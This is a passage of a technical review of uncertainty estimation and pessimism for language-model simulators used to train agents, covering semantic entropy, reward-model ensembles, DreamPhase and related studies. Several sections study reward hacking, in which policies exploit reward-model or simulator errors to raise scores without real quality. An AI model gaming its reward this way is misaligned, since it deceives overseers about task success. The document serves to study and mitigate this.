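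LOGIGEN also bases its reward on the database instead of the messages. At the start of a task, a program counts the differences between the database and a target copy. The reward for each step is the fraction of these initial differences that it removes, and blocked actions are penalized. If two records need updating, correctly updating one removes half the differences and earns 0.5. An agent can't earn this reward just by getting the system to produce a success message.

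After training on LOGIGEN's data, a model with 32 billion parameters improved from 40.7 to 79.5 per cent of tasks completed on τ²-Bench, a test of agents that must follow rules while changing a database. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the strict rules, because the model also learned from many successful examples. A language model still plays the customer in LOGIGEN's conversations, so agents could learn habits that suit that model better than real customers.

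Where no code exists, developers can tell the simulator which errors to produce. One set of instructions in *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives the simulated computer only 2 GB of free disk space. When an agent installs a large software package, the download must proceed normally, the installation must then fail with a specific "no space left" error, and later commands must show a full disk. Other instructions add occasional tool errors or batch operations that only partly succeed. Agents gained more from simulators with such instructions than from those without, but the instructions cover only failures that someone thought of in advance. Temporary errors can also teach an agent to repeat the same call, whereas an expired returns period requires it to change its plan.

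Another remedy is to train the simulator on failures. Liu and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on a mixture of 1,000 failed calls, 1,000 successful calls that changed nothing and 4,230 calls that changed the state. On the 100 calls that should have changed nothing, it got 78 per cent of the messages right, compared with none for the model trained only on state-changing calls. But on calls with 7 to 12 changes, the share of fully correct states fell from 32 to 12 per cent, and the average over all 400 calls fell from 47.5 to 45.3 per cent. As with VLAW's simulator, the trade-off is probably worthwhile for training agents. However, the failed calls came from existing trajectories, and a policy in training may fail in ways that those trajectories do not contain.

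## How can the uncertainty of a language-model simulator be estimated?

Training a simulator on logged failures does not prepare it for every failure a policy will find, so developers need to know which predictions are unreliable. In control, disagreement within an ensemble of models is a rough sign of an unreliable prediction. Possible substitutes for language-model simulators include the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, how much its answers vary when it is asked repeatedly, and checks against a database. Some need almost no extra computation, but most fail when the simulator gives the same wrong answer every time.

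### Why text needs a different measure

In control tasks, a program can measure disagreement by subtracting one network's numerical output from another's, but it can't subtract one piece of text from another. Counting shared words is unreliable too, because "Order 118 is now cancelled" and "Your cancellation request went through" mean the same thing with almost no words in common, while "Order 118 was cancelled" and "Order 118 was not cancelled" mean opposite things and differ by one word.

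Correct output also varies in harmless ways. A terminal gives a new process number each time the same command runs, and a shop's reply may include the time to the second. An uncertainty measure that counts these differences will be high on nearly every step.

Ensembles of language models also take a lot of compute to train. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed 43 hours on eight high-end graphics processors to fine-tune one simulator with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Fine-tuning an ensemble of five would take about nine days on the same hardware.

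### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, turn these into one confidence score for a predicted reply of n tokens:

q = exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n].

The score takes almost no extra computation, although some commercial models don't reveal token probabilities.

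The main weakness of q is that it weights every token equally. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the word "cancelled" in a 50-token reply and 1 to every other token. Then q is 0.993. If the model instead assigns 1 to "cancelled" but 0.1 to each of the last two digits of a time in the reply, q is 0.912. Uncertainty about the harmless digits therefore lowers q far more than uncertainty about the cancellation. Length also matters, since the same 0.7 probability in a 500-token page gives a q of 0.9993. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in the logs of machine-learning programs, where a few tokens give the result and many more show progress.

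The tokens after a mistake are also poor evidence of it. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) found that the first invented token in a passage is far easier to detect than later ones. Once a simulator has written "cancelled", for example, a notice about the refund becomes likely, whether or not the cancellation was right.

Ko and colleagues' simulator reads a machine-learning program and predicts what the terminal would print if the program ran. The first token it generates is one of 82 outcome labels, such as "no error" or a particular type of crash. The probability of that label is the confidence score, so neither the length nor the wording of the output that follows affects it.

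On 1,700 programs that were not in the simulator's training data, the predicted terminal output matched the real output 77.9 per cent of the time, according to a language-model judge, and the match rate rose with the confidence score. The training data probably helped, because more than half of its 497,056 programs had crashed, which gave the simulator many examples of failure. But the test programs came from the same 17 tasks as the training programs. On three new tasks, accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent, and the confidence score would have to fall by a similar amount to remain a good guide to accuracy.

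Zhang and colleagues tested the average-based score q in two text environments, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. In most settings, more confident predictions were more often exactly right. The agent normally read each prediction before it acted, and the researchers then tried hiding the low-confidence ones. This raised the success rate by 1.1 to 7.5 percentage points in all eight combinations of environment, agent type and language model. In two of the eight, the agent still did better without any simulator.

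Useful cut-offs for q were mostly around 0.99999, so high that one token with a probability of 0.99 is enough for a 50-token reply to be rejected. The best cut-off ranged from 0.999 in one setting to 0.999999 in another, so a developer can't reuse one value across settings.

Both simulators had examples of real transitions to learn from or consult. A model without them may be just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) tested an off-the-shelf model with 8 billion parameters on predicting people's next "like" in Luxembourgish online data. The model was right 54 per cent of the time. It gave its correct answers an average probability of 0.75 and its wrong ones 0.72, so the probabilities were almost useless for telling them apart.

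### Sampling several replies and grouping them by meaning

Suppose an agent sends the command "cancel order 118" to a simulated shop. A program asks the simulator for ten replies, and another language model sorts them by meaning. Seven replies report that the order is cancelled, and three report that it has already shipped. The entropy of this split, which measures how evenly the replies divide, is

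−0.7 × ln 0.7 − 0.3 × ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61 nats.

Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's sampled replies after sorting them by meaning. Measured in nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms, it is 0 if all the replies agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. Without the sorting, ten differently worded replies would count as ten outcomes, with an entropy of 2.30, even if they all meant the same thing.

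Now suppose all ten replies report a cancellation, but the real shop refuses because the order has shipped. The entropy is 0 even though the answer is wrong. Sampling can show that the model is uncertain, but it can't reveal something the model never learned. If every cancellation in the logs succeeded, the simulator may predict success every time it is sampled.

Ten samples can also miss real uncertainty. If the simulator gives the reply "already shipped" a probability of 5 per cent, it will be missing from all ten samples about 60 per cent of the time. High entropy may also reflect only randomness that the simulator has learned correctly, such as a server that times out three times in ten.

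Sorting replies into equivalent groups adds errors of its own. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) measures uncertainty about an agent's own actions and uses a language model to judge whether two actions are equivalent. Checked against the actions' actual effects on a database over 1,365 pairs, the judge had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.93, meaning that it recognised 93 per cent of the equivalent pairs. If ten replies were all equivalent and a judge with this recall compared the other nine with the first, it would match all nine only about half the time, assuming independent errors. Wrongly separating one reply from the other nine gives an entropy of 0.33 where the true value is 0.

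For tools that change a database, a program can compare the changes instead of the messages and ignore fields such as timestamps. This needs no judge, but the simulator must output its state changes in a fixed format.

Repeated sampling is also slow. The simulator that Zhang and colleagues built on a 26-billion-parameter model takes about 1.5 seconds per step on one graphics processor. At that speed, a 30-step rollout takes about 44 seconds with one reply per step and over seven minutes with ten, not counting any time spent sorting the replies.

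### Comparing different models

Developers can estimate a simulator's uncertainty by comparing it with other models, which may be right where it is wrong. They can use simulators from different companies or several separately fine-tuned copies of one model. The copies share a base model and usually the same logs, so they are likely to share errors, as the networks in a control ensemble do. Models from different companies can also make the same mistake, as in the wildlife example from EnvSimBench, where models from three companies all rejected valid latitudes.

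Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, compare a language model with a much smaller network of a different kind. Their method, Hybrid-WM, works on tasks made of linked items, each with a status such as pending, completed or failed. The small network trains on true transitions. At each step:

1. The small network predicts the result of every available action. The language model receives the most promising and the riskiest of these predictions.
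2. The language model chooses an action and predicts which items will change.
3. A program divides the number of items that both models expect to change by the number that at least one of them expects to change. If the language model predicts changes to items A and B and the small network predicts changes to B and C, the overlap is 1/3.
4. If the overlap is low, the language model sees the small network's prediction and revises its own prediction or its action. If the overlap is moderate, the program raises its estimate of the action's risk.

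With GPT-4o-mini as the planner, the method reduced the share of item statuses that the language model predicted wrongly from 17.6 to 3.5 per cent, while using about 20 per cent more tokens. The agent completed every task with or without the method, so success could not improve. On a harder set of tasks, in which the agent searched a graph of facts, success rose from 83.3 to 87.2 per cent, but the share of wrongly predicted statuses fell only from 88.8 to 79.7 per cent. Most of the paper's other results, including a rise in success from 66.8 to 83.8 per cent, come from a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini's behaviour, not from a language model.

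The overlap has two weaknesses as an uncertainty signal. It compares which items change but not what they change to. If one model predicts that a payment will complete and the other predicts that it will fail, both predict a change, so the overlap is 1. The language model also receives some of the small network's predictions before making its own, so agreement may partly come from copying. A cleaner test would collect the two predictions independently and compare the predicted statuses.

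### Stated confidence

The cheapest method that works with any commercial model is to ask the model for the probability that its answer is right. Little theory explains why this probability should be accurate. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) also argues that it becomes inflated and unreliable as an agent's history grows and fills with noisy output.

The table compares how well stated confidence and two scores based on token probabilities identified the tasks that an agent would fail on τ²-Bench. Each value is the chance that a failed task is rated more uncertain than a successful one, so a coin flip would score 0.5.

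| Agent and type of task | Average reward | Negative log-probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Most of these scores are only a little better than chance, but they don't show how well the same signals would work for simulators. Oh and colleagues define the uncertainty of a whole task as a sum that includes the uncertainty of each agent action and each environment response. A simulator's uncertainty is about the responses, while the scores in the table average over the actions only. An agent can also fail a task for reasons unrelated to its confidence. For example, *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* warns that some failures may come from the simulated customer.

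### Distance from logged transitions

All the signals so far come from a model's own predictions. For other world models, Wen and colleagues instead measured support in the data. For text, that could mean measuring how far a new state and action are from the nearest logged transition. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, which lets a program calculate these distances. This takes one embedding and one search per step.

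The result depends on which text the program compares. Zhang and colleagues retrieve similar past transitions to help their simulator predict. In ALFWorld, matching only the words of the action ranked the right transition first 78 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for matching the full state and action. State descriptions there are long and repetitive, so they outweigh the action in the comparison. In ScienceWorld, the figures were 69 and 65 per cent.

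For order 118, a distance that compares only actions would be misleading. If the log contains a hundred successful cancellations, the distance is tiny because the commands differ only in the order number. But if none of those orders had shipped, the log gives no evidence about whether order 118 can be cancelled. A useful distance would have to include the order's status and leave out most of the rest of the page. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes Trace2Env, a simulator that first retrieves relevant transitions and then separately checks whether each one applies to the current situation.

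Embeddings can also measure a simulator's error directly when the real next state is available. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduces a training method, RWML, that does this:

1. Run the agent in the real environment and record every state, action and next state.
2. Have the same model predict the next state from the history and the action.
3. Compute the distance between the embeddings of the predicted and real states, as one minus their cosine similarity.
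4. Give a reward of 1 if the distance is below a threshold and 0 otherwise, and train the model on this reward.

RWML also uses repeated sampling to prepare its training data. A separate model predicts each recorded next state ten times, and RWML drops 90 per cent of the transitions that the model nearly always predicts correctly, so that training concentrates on the harder ones.

Without any reward for completing tasks, RWML raised an agent's success rate from 13.0 to 32.6 per cent on ALFWorld and from 31.9 to 38.8 per cent on τ²-Bench. Training the same models to reproduce the exact wording of the next state lowered the rates to 2.8 and 27.9 per cent. Comparing meanings therefore worked better than comparing words, although RWML also lets the model reason before it predicts, which may explain some of the difference. After further training on task success, the RWML agents reached 87.9 and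 43.7 per cent, compared with 81.0 and 38.0 per cent for agents trained only on task success.

RWML's distance requires the real next state, so it can't be used to detect errors during a simulated rollout. The distance may also be small when the error is serious, because an embedding model could place "order cancelled" and "order not cancelled" close together.

### Checks against rules, code and state

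A program can also check a predicted reply against known facts. The simplest check is whether the reply has the right format. A stronger one applies the predicted change to a copy of the state and checks whether it breaks any rules, as Trace2Env does before it accepts any change. If the state records that order 118 has shipped and a rule forbids cancelling shipped orders, this check catches the error that all ten samples shared.

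The comparison has to include the agent's call as well as the simulator's message and predicted state. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that requested an analysis of one stock, Toyota. DeepSeek-V3.2 returned a message saying that it had analysed two, and its predicted state contained invented figures for Sony. A program that compared only the message and the state would miss the error because both include two stocks, but comparing either one with the call would reveal it.

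Checks also need information that a simulator may not store. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) tested two simulators of app screens on pairs of situations that look identical but differ in hidden information, such as the clipboard's contents. When the simulators saw only the screen, neither got both halves of any pair right. With an estimate of the hidden state, they got 79 and 81 per cent of the pairs right. Repeated sampling could at best show that several outcomes are possible, whereas a record of the clipboard would show which one is correct.

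Simple checks run in a fraction of a second and don't depend on the model's confidence. But they catch only violations of rules that someone has written down, and developers who have all the rules and the full state can often run the real code instead of a simulator.

### Tests on web pages, apps and tools

No study from 2026 appears to have tested whether an uncertainty score predicts a simulator's errors on web pages, apps or tool calls. The closest tests used the terminal output of machine-learning programs (Ko and colleagues) and text games (Zhang and colleagues).

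Such a test would need little new data, because EnvSimBench already contains 400 tool calls with known results. Researchers could compute each signal for every predicted result and count how often it is higher for a wrong prediction than for a right one. For replies without a single correct wording, RWML's distance could give an approximate label. The test should also include calls chosen by an agent that trained in the simulator, because a signal can do worse on policies that exploit the model, as ensemble estimates did on the half-cheetah.

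### Using a score when the reward comes at the end

The three constructions below adapt the methods from control to tasks with a single reward at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. None of the studies above used these constructions to train an agent in a language-model simulator, and the numbers are illustrative.

**Subtracting from the final reward.** If uₜ is the uncertainty at step t, the agent receives

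R − λ(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_H),

where R is the simulated reward, H is the number of steps and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The argument behind MOPO's bound supports this form. Let εₜ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real environment give to any set of replies at step t. When the reward lies between 0 and 1, replacing one simulated reply with a real one changes the expected reward by at most εₜ. If uₜ were always at least εₜ, then λ = 1 would make the penalised reward a lower bound, on average, on the real one.

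For a simulated agent task, *Memphis* (2026) derives a related bound that weights each error by how often the agent reaches it in the real environment. The researchers did not estimate the errors, so the bound has no numerical value.

Entropy is a poor substitute for εₜ. If seven of the ten replies about order 118 cancel it and three refuse, ε is about 0.7 when the real shop always refuses and 0.3 when it always cancels, but the entropy is 0.61 in both cases. When all ten replies are wrong, ε is close to 1 and the entropy is 0. A signal that ranks errors well can still have the wrong scale. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), ensemble disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error, yet only 4.6 per cent of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the 68 per cent expected from a calibrated estimate. Developers would therefore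 have to tune λ against real results.

Summing the uncertainties also penalizes long tasks. With λ = 1 and an uncertainty of 0.03 at every step, an agent that succeeds after 40 steps gets a return of −0.2, less than it would get by giving up immediately. Capping the total penalty below 1 or using only the largest uₜ avoids this.

Some training algorithms also cancel the effect of λ. RWML uses GRPO, a common algorithm that runs several rollouts of the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four rollouts all succeed, with penalties of 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Without penalties, all four would score 0 and the agent would learn nothing from them. With penalties, the most uncertain rollout scores −1.73 and the others +0.58. Penalties ten times as large would give the same scores, so a small difference in uncertainty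 can strongly affect what the agent learns.

A program can weight a rollout by multiplying together the share of replies that agree at each step, much as Wen and colleagues multiply trust along a simulated rollout. If nine steps have full agreement and one has 0.7, the weight is 0.7. Multiplying the reward by this weight makes a doubtful success worth less, but never less than a failure. Applying the weight to the training update instead also reduces what the agent learns from doubtful failures, which helps when the simulator generates a false refusal. But the weight shrinks quickly in long tasks. Thirty steps with 0.95 agreement at each give a weight of 0.21.

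**Stopping the rollout.** A program can end the rollout when the uncertainty passes a threshold, as in MOReL. The task then has no outcome, so the developer has to decide what reward to give. A reward of 0 treats every uncertain call as a failure, so the agent may learn to avoid calls such as cancelling an order, even when a customer asks for it. Discarding the rollout avoids that problem, but if each step has a 5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, 79 per cent of 30-step rollouts would be discarded, and the agent would practise mainly on tasks where the simulator's uncertainty is low.

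When the simulator's prediction for a step is doubtful, it may be better to run the step for real. Ko and colleagues do this while an agent searches for a good machine-learning program, although they don't train the agent on the results. The agent runs a program when the simulator's confidence is low or when the predicted score would be a new best. This cut execution time by 30 to 40 per cent, with little change in the quality of the final programs. In a separate comparison, the method took 19 per cent less execution time than skipping runs at random, for similar quality, so the confidence score was useful for choosing which runs to skip.

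Ko and colleagues could also reward uncertainty, because promising programs are run before the agent submits them. One of their search methods adds a bonus for uncertain candidates, in case the simulator has underrated them. In a test that changed only the bonus, the agent's average leaderboard percentile was 45.4 with it and 38.6 without it. Each candidate is a complete program that can run on its own, but checking the cancellation of order 118 in the middle of a task would require a copy of the shop in which the order has the same status as in the simulation.

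## What happened when pessimism was tried on language models?

Language-model developers have mostly applied pessimism to the reward. Several models score each reply, and training uses a cautious combination of their scores. Much less work applies pessimism to a simulator's predictions. One web agent uses an uncertainty penalty to choose between simulated plans, but its language model stays frozen, so the result doesn't show what pessimism does during training.

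### Ensembles of reward models

Chat models learn partly from human preferences. People compare two replies to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to score the preferred reply higher. The chat model then trains to write replies that score highly. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, the chat model can exploit its errors, so that the score keeps rising while the quality of the replies starts to fall. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

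*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an ensemble prevents this. Because human judges are expensive, the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model compared pairs of replies, and in some experiments the researchers reversed a quarter of its choices to imitate disagreement between people. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the comparisons. All five started from the same pretrained language model and used the same data. They differed only in random seed, which changed the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer.

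The researchers combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus λ times the variance. They cite MOPO for the last rule, although the variance here measures disagreement between models and MOPO's default penalty does not. The table shows the three rules applied to two invented replies, with λ = 0.5.

| Reply | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
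|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3.5 from every model | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The plain average prefers A because of a single outlier, while both cautious rules prefer B.

In the first experiment, a program sampled up to 12,500 replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent over a single reward model, and by up to about 75 per cent when some labels were wrong. With wrong labels, using the plain average still led to overoptimisation, but using the cautious rules did not.

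In the second experiment, the language model was trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, removed the rest at a weight of 0.01 without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large, and performance suffered. The cautious rules and the KL penalty therefore worked better together than either did alone.

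As expected, with noisy labels the reward models' disagreement grew about 2.5 times during training when the policy maximised their plain average, but only about 20 per cent when the reward included the variance penalty. Most reasonable values of λ worked well, unlike on D4RL, where the best penalty weight varied greatly between datasets. Four and five reward models did about equally well, and three did noticeably worse.

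### Why the reward models shared errors

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained reward models on preferences from real people and examined how much the members of an ensemble differ.

Eisenstein and colleagues first had to make the reward models' scores comparable. Preference data only show which of two replies is better, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt and fit the data equally well. Suppose one model gives two replies 10 and 9, and another gives them 1 and 2. The lowest score for each reply is then 1 and 2, so the outcome depends only on the second model. They added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero, which removes the arbitrary constant.

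They then pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Within a size, the models differed only in the random seed, which also determined the part of the pretraining data each one saw. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task at each size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay true to a source.

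The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, but they differed once a policy searched for high scores. When two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 replies to a prompt, their top-scoring replies differed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same replies, while models from other runs gave those replies significantly lower scores. An ensemble of models that share pretraining, like those Coste and colleagues used, therefore misses many of the errors that a policy exploits.

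The team used its largest reward models to choose the best of many sampled summaries, then measured how often an even larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to the original policy's. It did so 85.3 per cent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90 per cent with an ensemble of separately pretrained models. Most of this gain came from combining different models rather than from pessimism. Averaging the ensemble's scores was usually the best method or close to it, while taking the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives.

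Even separately pretrained ensembles had shared errors. After reinforcement learning:

- about half of the assistant's replies contained lists, against about 8 per cent of the replies in the preference data;
- summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the post;
- summaries that had trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

Every member of each ensemble rewarded these habits. For example, people had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training pushed that preference far beyond anything in the data.

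As with ensembles of simulators, disagreement between models doesn't reveal an error they all share, and taking the lowest score doesn't correct it. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same direction.

Pretraining each model separately would probably also make an ensemble of language-model simulators more varied. But few developers could afford to do this at the size of a current frontier model, and in these experiments separately pretrained models still shared some errors.

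The amount of reward hacking detected also depends on the evaluator. A second evaluation with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the preference data, detected more reward hacking than evaluation with the larger reward model did. Coste and colleagues used only one gold model, so they could not detect errors that it shared with the smaller models.

### Cheaper ensembles

Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one reward model three output layers that each produce a score. In its tests, this model reached a gold score similar to that of three full reward models, with one pass through the training data instead of three. But the three outputs share almost all their weights, so they could easily share errors. *UMM-RM* (2025), in its review of earlier work, reports that ensembles of LoRA adapters,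 which are small sets of added weights, resist reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers, though the adapters still share one pretrained model.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the trained model's probabilities imply a reward for each reply. The method trains several models and takes a worst-case combination of their implied rewards. It then accepts or rejects sampled replies so that the accepted ones follow the pessimistic policy, without training that policy directly.

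All of these methods score a finished reply and do not predict what a website or a terminal would do next, so they apply pessimism to the reward but not to the environment.

### DreamPhase: pessimism when choosing an action

*DreamPhase* (Mohajer Hamidi, Ye and Plataniotis, 2026) applies an uncertainty penalty to an agent that plans in a learned simulator. The simulator represents each web page as a latent state, a compact list of numbers, and predicts how an action changes that state. The agent's language model only receives advice based on these predictions and never trains on them.

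A third-party summary of *DreamPhase* on the website PaperNotes describes the steps before each action:

1. Convert the current page into a latent state.
2. Simulate M possible futures of H steps. The frozen language model proposes each action, and the simulator predicts the next state and turns it back into text for the model to read.
3. Score each future as G − βu, where G is its estimated value and u is its uncertainty, and pick the one with the highest score.
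4. If u is at or below a threshold τ, turn that future into a short piece of advice, at most about 30 tokens, and add it to the language model's instructions. Otherwise, ignore the simulation and choose an action from the real history alone.

Step 3 resembles MOPO's graded penalty, and step 4 resembles MOReL's threshold. Suppose one future has G = 5 and u = 0.6, and another has G = 4.5 and u = 0.1. With β = 2, their scores are 3.8 and 4.3, so the second future scores higher, and it passes the gate at τ = 0.3. With β = 0.5, their scores are 4.7 and 4.45, so the first future scores higher but fails the gate. The agent then discards the whole simulation, including the second future, which would have passed.

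DreamPhase estimates the uncertainty u by running the language model several times with random parts of its network switched off, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. The uncertainty is high when different runs give high probability to different actions. If one run gives "buy" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, with "go back" as the only alternative, u is 0.37 nats. If both give 0.5, u is 0 because the runs give the same probabilities.

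This measures the policy's uncertainty about which action to take, whereas MOPO and MOReL estimate the simulator's uncertainty about what will happen. Suppose the simulator shows an order going through for an item that is out of stock. The language model may have little uncertainty about its next click, so u stays low and the false success passes the gate. A garbled prediction might raise u, but a plausible mistake probably would not. The theoretical bound reported in the summary includes an error term that grows with every step at which the gate fails, and dropout does not directly measure how often that happens.

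DreamPhase's simulator learned from trajectories that a frozen LLaMA-2-7B recorded on the benchmarks' training tasks. With the same model as its policy, DreamPhase averaged 50.1 over eight agent tasks, compared with 42.3 for ARMAP-M, which searches by acting in the real environment. Among the tasks in the summary, the largest gain was on simulated science experiments, where DreamPhase scored 72.4 and ARMAP-M scored 51.2. A third method, AgentGym, scored slightly higher than DreamPhase on two other tasks.

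On WebShop, Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues report that real calls per episode fell from an average of about 40 with ARMAP-M to under 10. The success rate hardly changed, at 61.8 per cent against 60.2. They also report about a fifth as many irreversible actions, such as confirming a purchase.

Much of that safety gain may come from making fewer real calls. If irreversible actions made up the same share of calls for both methods, cutting calls from 39.8 to 9.3 would reduce irreversible actions by a factor of 4.3. The reported fivefold reduction therefore corresponds to a rate per call only about 14 per cent lower. Moving the search into a simulator could explain the whole reduction in calls, with or without an uncertainty estimate. To isolate the effect of the penalty and the gate, someone would have to compare DreamPhase with a version that sets β to zero and accepts every simulated future.

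The uncertainty estimate could also fail for reasons specific to latent simulators. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) note in *Biased Dreams* that using ensembles has limited exploitation in simulators that predict a robot's measured state, but they describe limitations of the same approach in latent simulators. Their finding does not apply directly to DreamPhase, which uses dropout instead of an ensemble, but it is a reason to test any uncertainty estimate against real outcomes.

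### Can conservative training increase reward hacking?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a more cautious policy was a less safe starting point for later training, contrary to what developers might expect. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B with DPO, each with a different value of β, which here sets how strongly training holds the policy to a reference model. They then trained each copy further on school maths problems from GSM8K. The reward was the average score of three Qwen3-1.7B reward models, trained on random resamples of general chat preferences. They tracked the share of correct answers separately.

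To measure damage from reward hacking, they divided the reward models' score and the accuracy by their starting values. They then added up the amount by which the score ratio exceeded the accuracy ratio at each point in training.

| β in the first stage | Damage from reward hacking | Average disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

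Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high β makes the policy's replies less varied, which moves them into areas where the reward models have little data. The reward models then disagree more, and the policy exploits their errors faster.

Their measurements support only the last part of this chain. Entropy, which measures how varied the replies are, was nearly the same for all three policies, at 0.81 to 0.82. The most conservative policy's replies were closer to the reward models' training data than the least conservative policy's. The appendix also proves that entropy does not fall as β rises, although the paper presents this as confirming that entropy does fall. The proved result makes sense, because a stronger pull towards a varied reference model keeps the policy varied.

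A more serious problem with the damage measure arises when a policy gets no answers right in its first batch, because the formula then divides by a tiny constant, about 0.0000001. Any later success makes the gap a very large negative number, and negative gaps count as zero. The gap for the lowest β reached about −3 million, which is what an accuracy of 36 per cent would produce after a first batch with no correct answers. That run may therefore look free of reward hacking because of its first batch.

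The evidence is weak in other ways too. Three results would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. The paper recommends at least three random seeds for such experiments but gives a single figure for each β, without a standard error. The KL penalty in the second stage also gets stronger as β rises, so the runs differ in more than their starting policy.

In the second stage, the policy maximised the average score of the reward models, with no penalty for their disagreement. Coste and colleagues had already found that averaging leaves room for exploitation. The experiment therefore tested a conservative start followed by training without an uncertainty penalty, so it isn't evidence against using such a penalty throughout.

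Simulated control provides better evidence that a cautious start can backfire. In the HiP3 experiments, policies that began with strong pessimism did worse than optimistic ones when the real environment differed from the logged data. Moving from chat preferences to maths problems may be a similar change, but three runs on one model family are not enough to show it.

### What the experiments tested

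The table shows which elements of MOPO and MOReL each experiment included.

| Element | Coste and colleagues | Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues | Sahoo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned simulator of the environment | No | Yes | No |
| Disagreement between separately trained models | Yes, about the reward | No, dropout in the policy | Measured but not penalised |
| Uncertainty subtracted from the score | Yes | Yes, when choosing a plan | No |
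| Cut-off for high uncertainty | No | Yes, rejects the plan | No |
| Policy trained on the pessimistic score | Yes, with PPO | No | No |

The evidence for reward ensembles is the strongest. Two groups tested them with different models and data, and both found that ensembles help but leave some overoptimisation in reinforcement learning. Their results show that a language model can learn from a pessimistic reward, at least for single replies. DreamPhase shows that an uncertainty penalty can fit into a web agent, but its policy never trains in the simulator and so has little opportunity to learn the simulator's errors. The agent's search can still favour simulated futures that look too good, though it chooses among a handful of candidates instead of training over thousands of updates.

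### Penalising uncertainty while an agent trains in a simulator

The closest later work, *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), uses GRPO to train a robot's vision-language-action policy inside a simulator that generates video. The simulator has no data from the target tasks, so it sometimes shows a convincing success that real physics would not allow. A general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, judges whether each simulated attempt succeeded, and the method penalises attempts where these verdicts disagree. It compares verdicts rather than videos because low-level visual differences are often irrelevant to the task.

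The same choice would suit text, though it would still miss a false success that looks convincing every time.

Recent methods for software and language tasks either handle unreliable predictions in ways other than pessimism or don't address them. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes WMRL, which uses a frozen language model's predictions of machine-learning experiment results as rewards. At every training step, the method rescales the predictions to match some real results. The rescaling never reverses the order of two predictions, so it can't correct the language model when it ranks a bad experiment above a good one.

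*Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) trains agents on simulated latent states without any uncertainty estimate. The paper lists this as a limitation because the policy can't distinguish confident predictions from ambiguous ones, and errors accumulate over long rollouts.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* describes a robotics experiment that could be adapted to test pessimism directly on language agents. Researchers trained policies for a four-legged robot in a learned simulator with several values of MOPO's λ, then ran each policy in a physics engine. Without a penalty, the policy earned more simulated reward and visited more uncertain states. Raising λ narrowed the gap between simulated and physics-engine returns but also lowered the simulated reward. A small gap may therefore simply reflect an overly conservative policy. A version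 with a language agent would need to report both the gap and the success rate in a real sandbox at each λ.

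## How are language-model simulators corrected with real trajectories during agent training?

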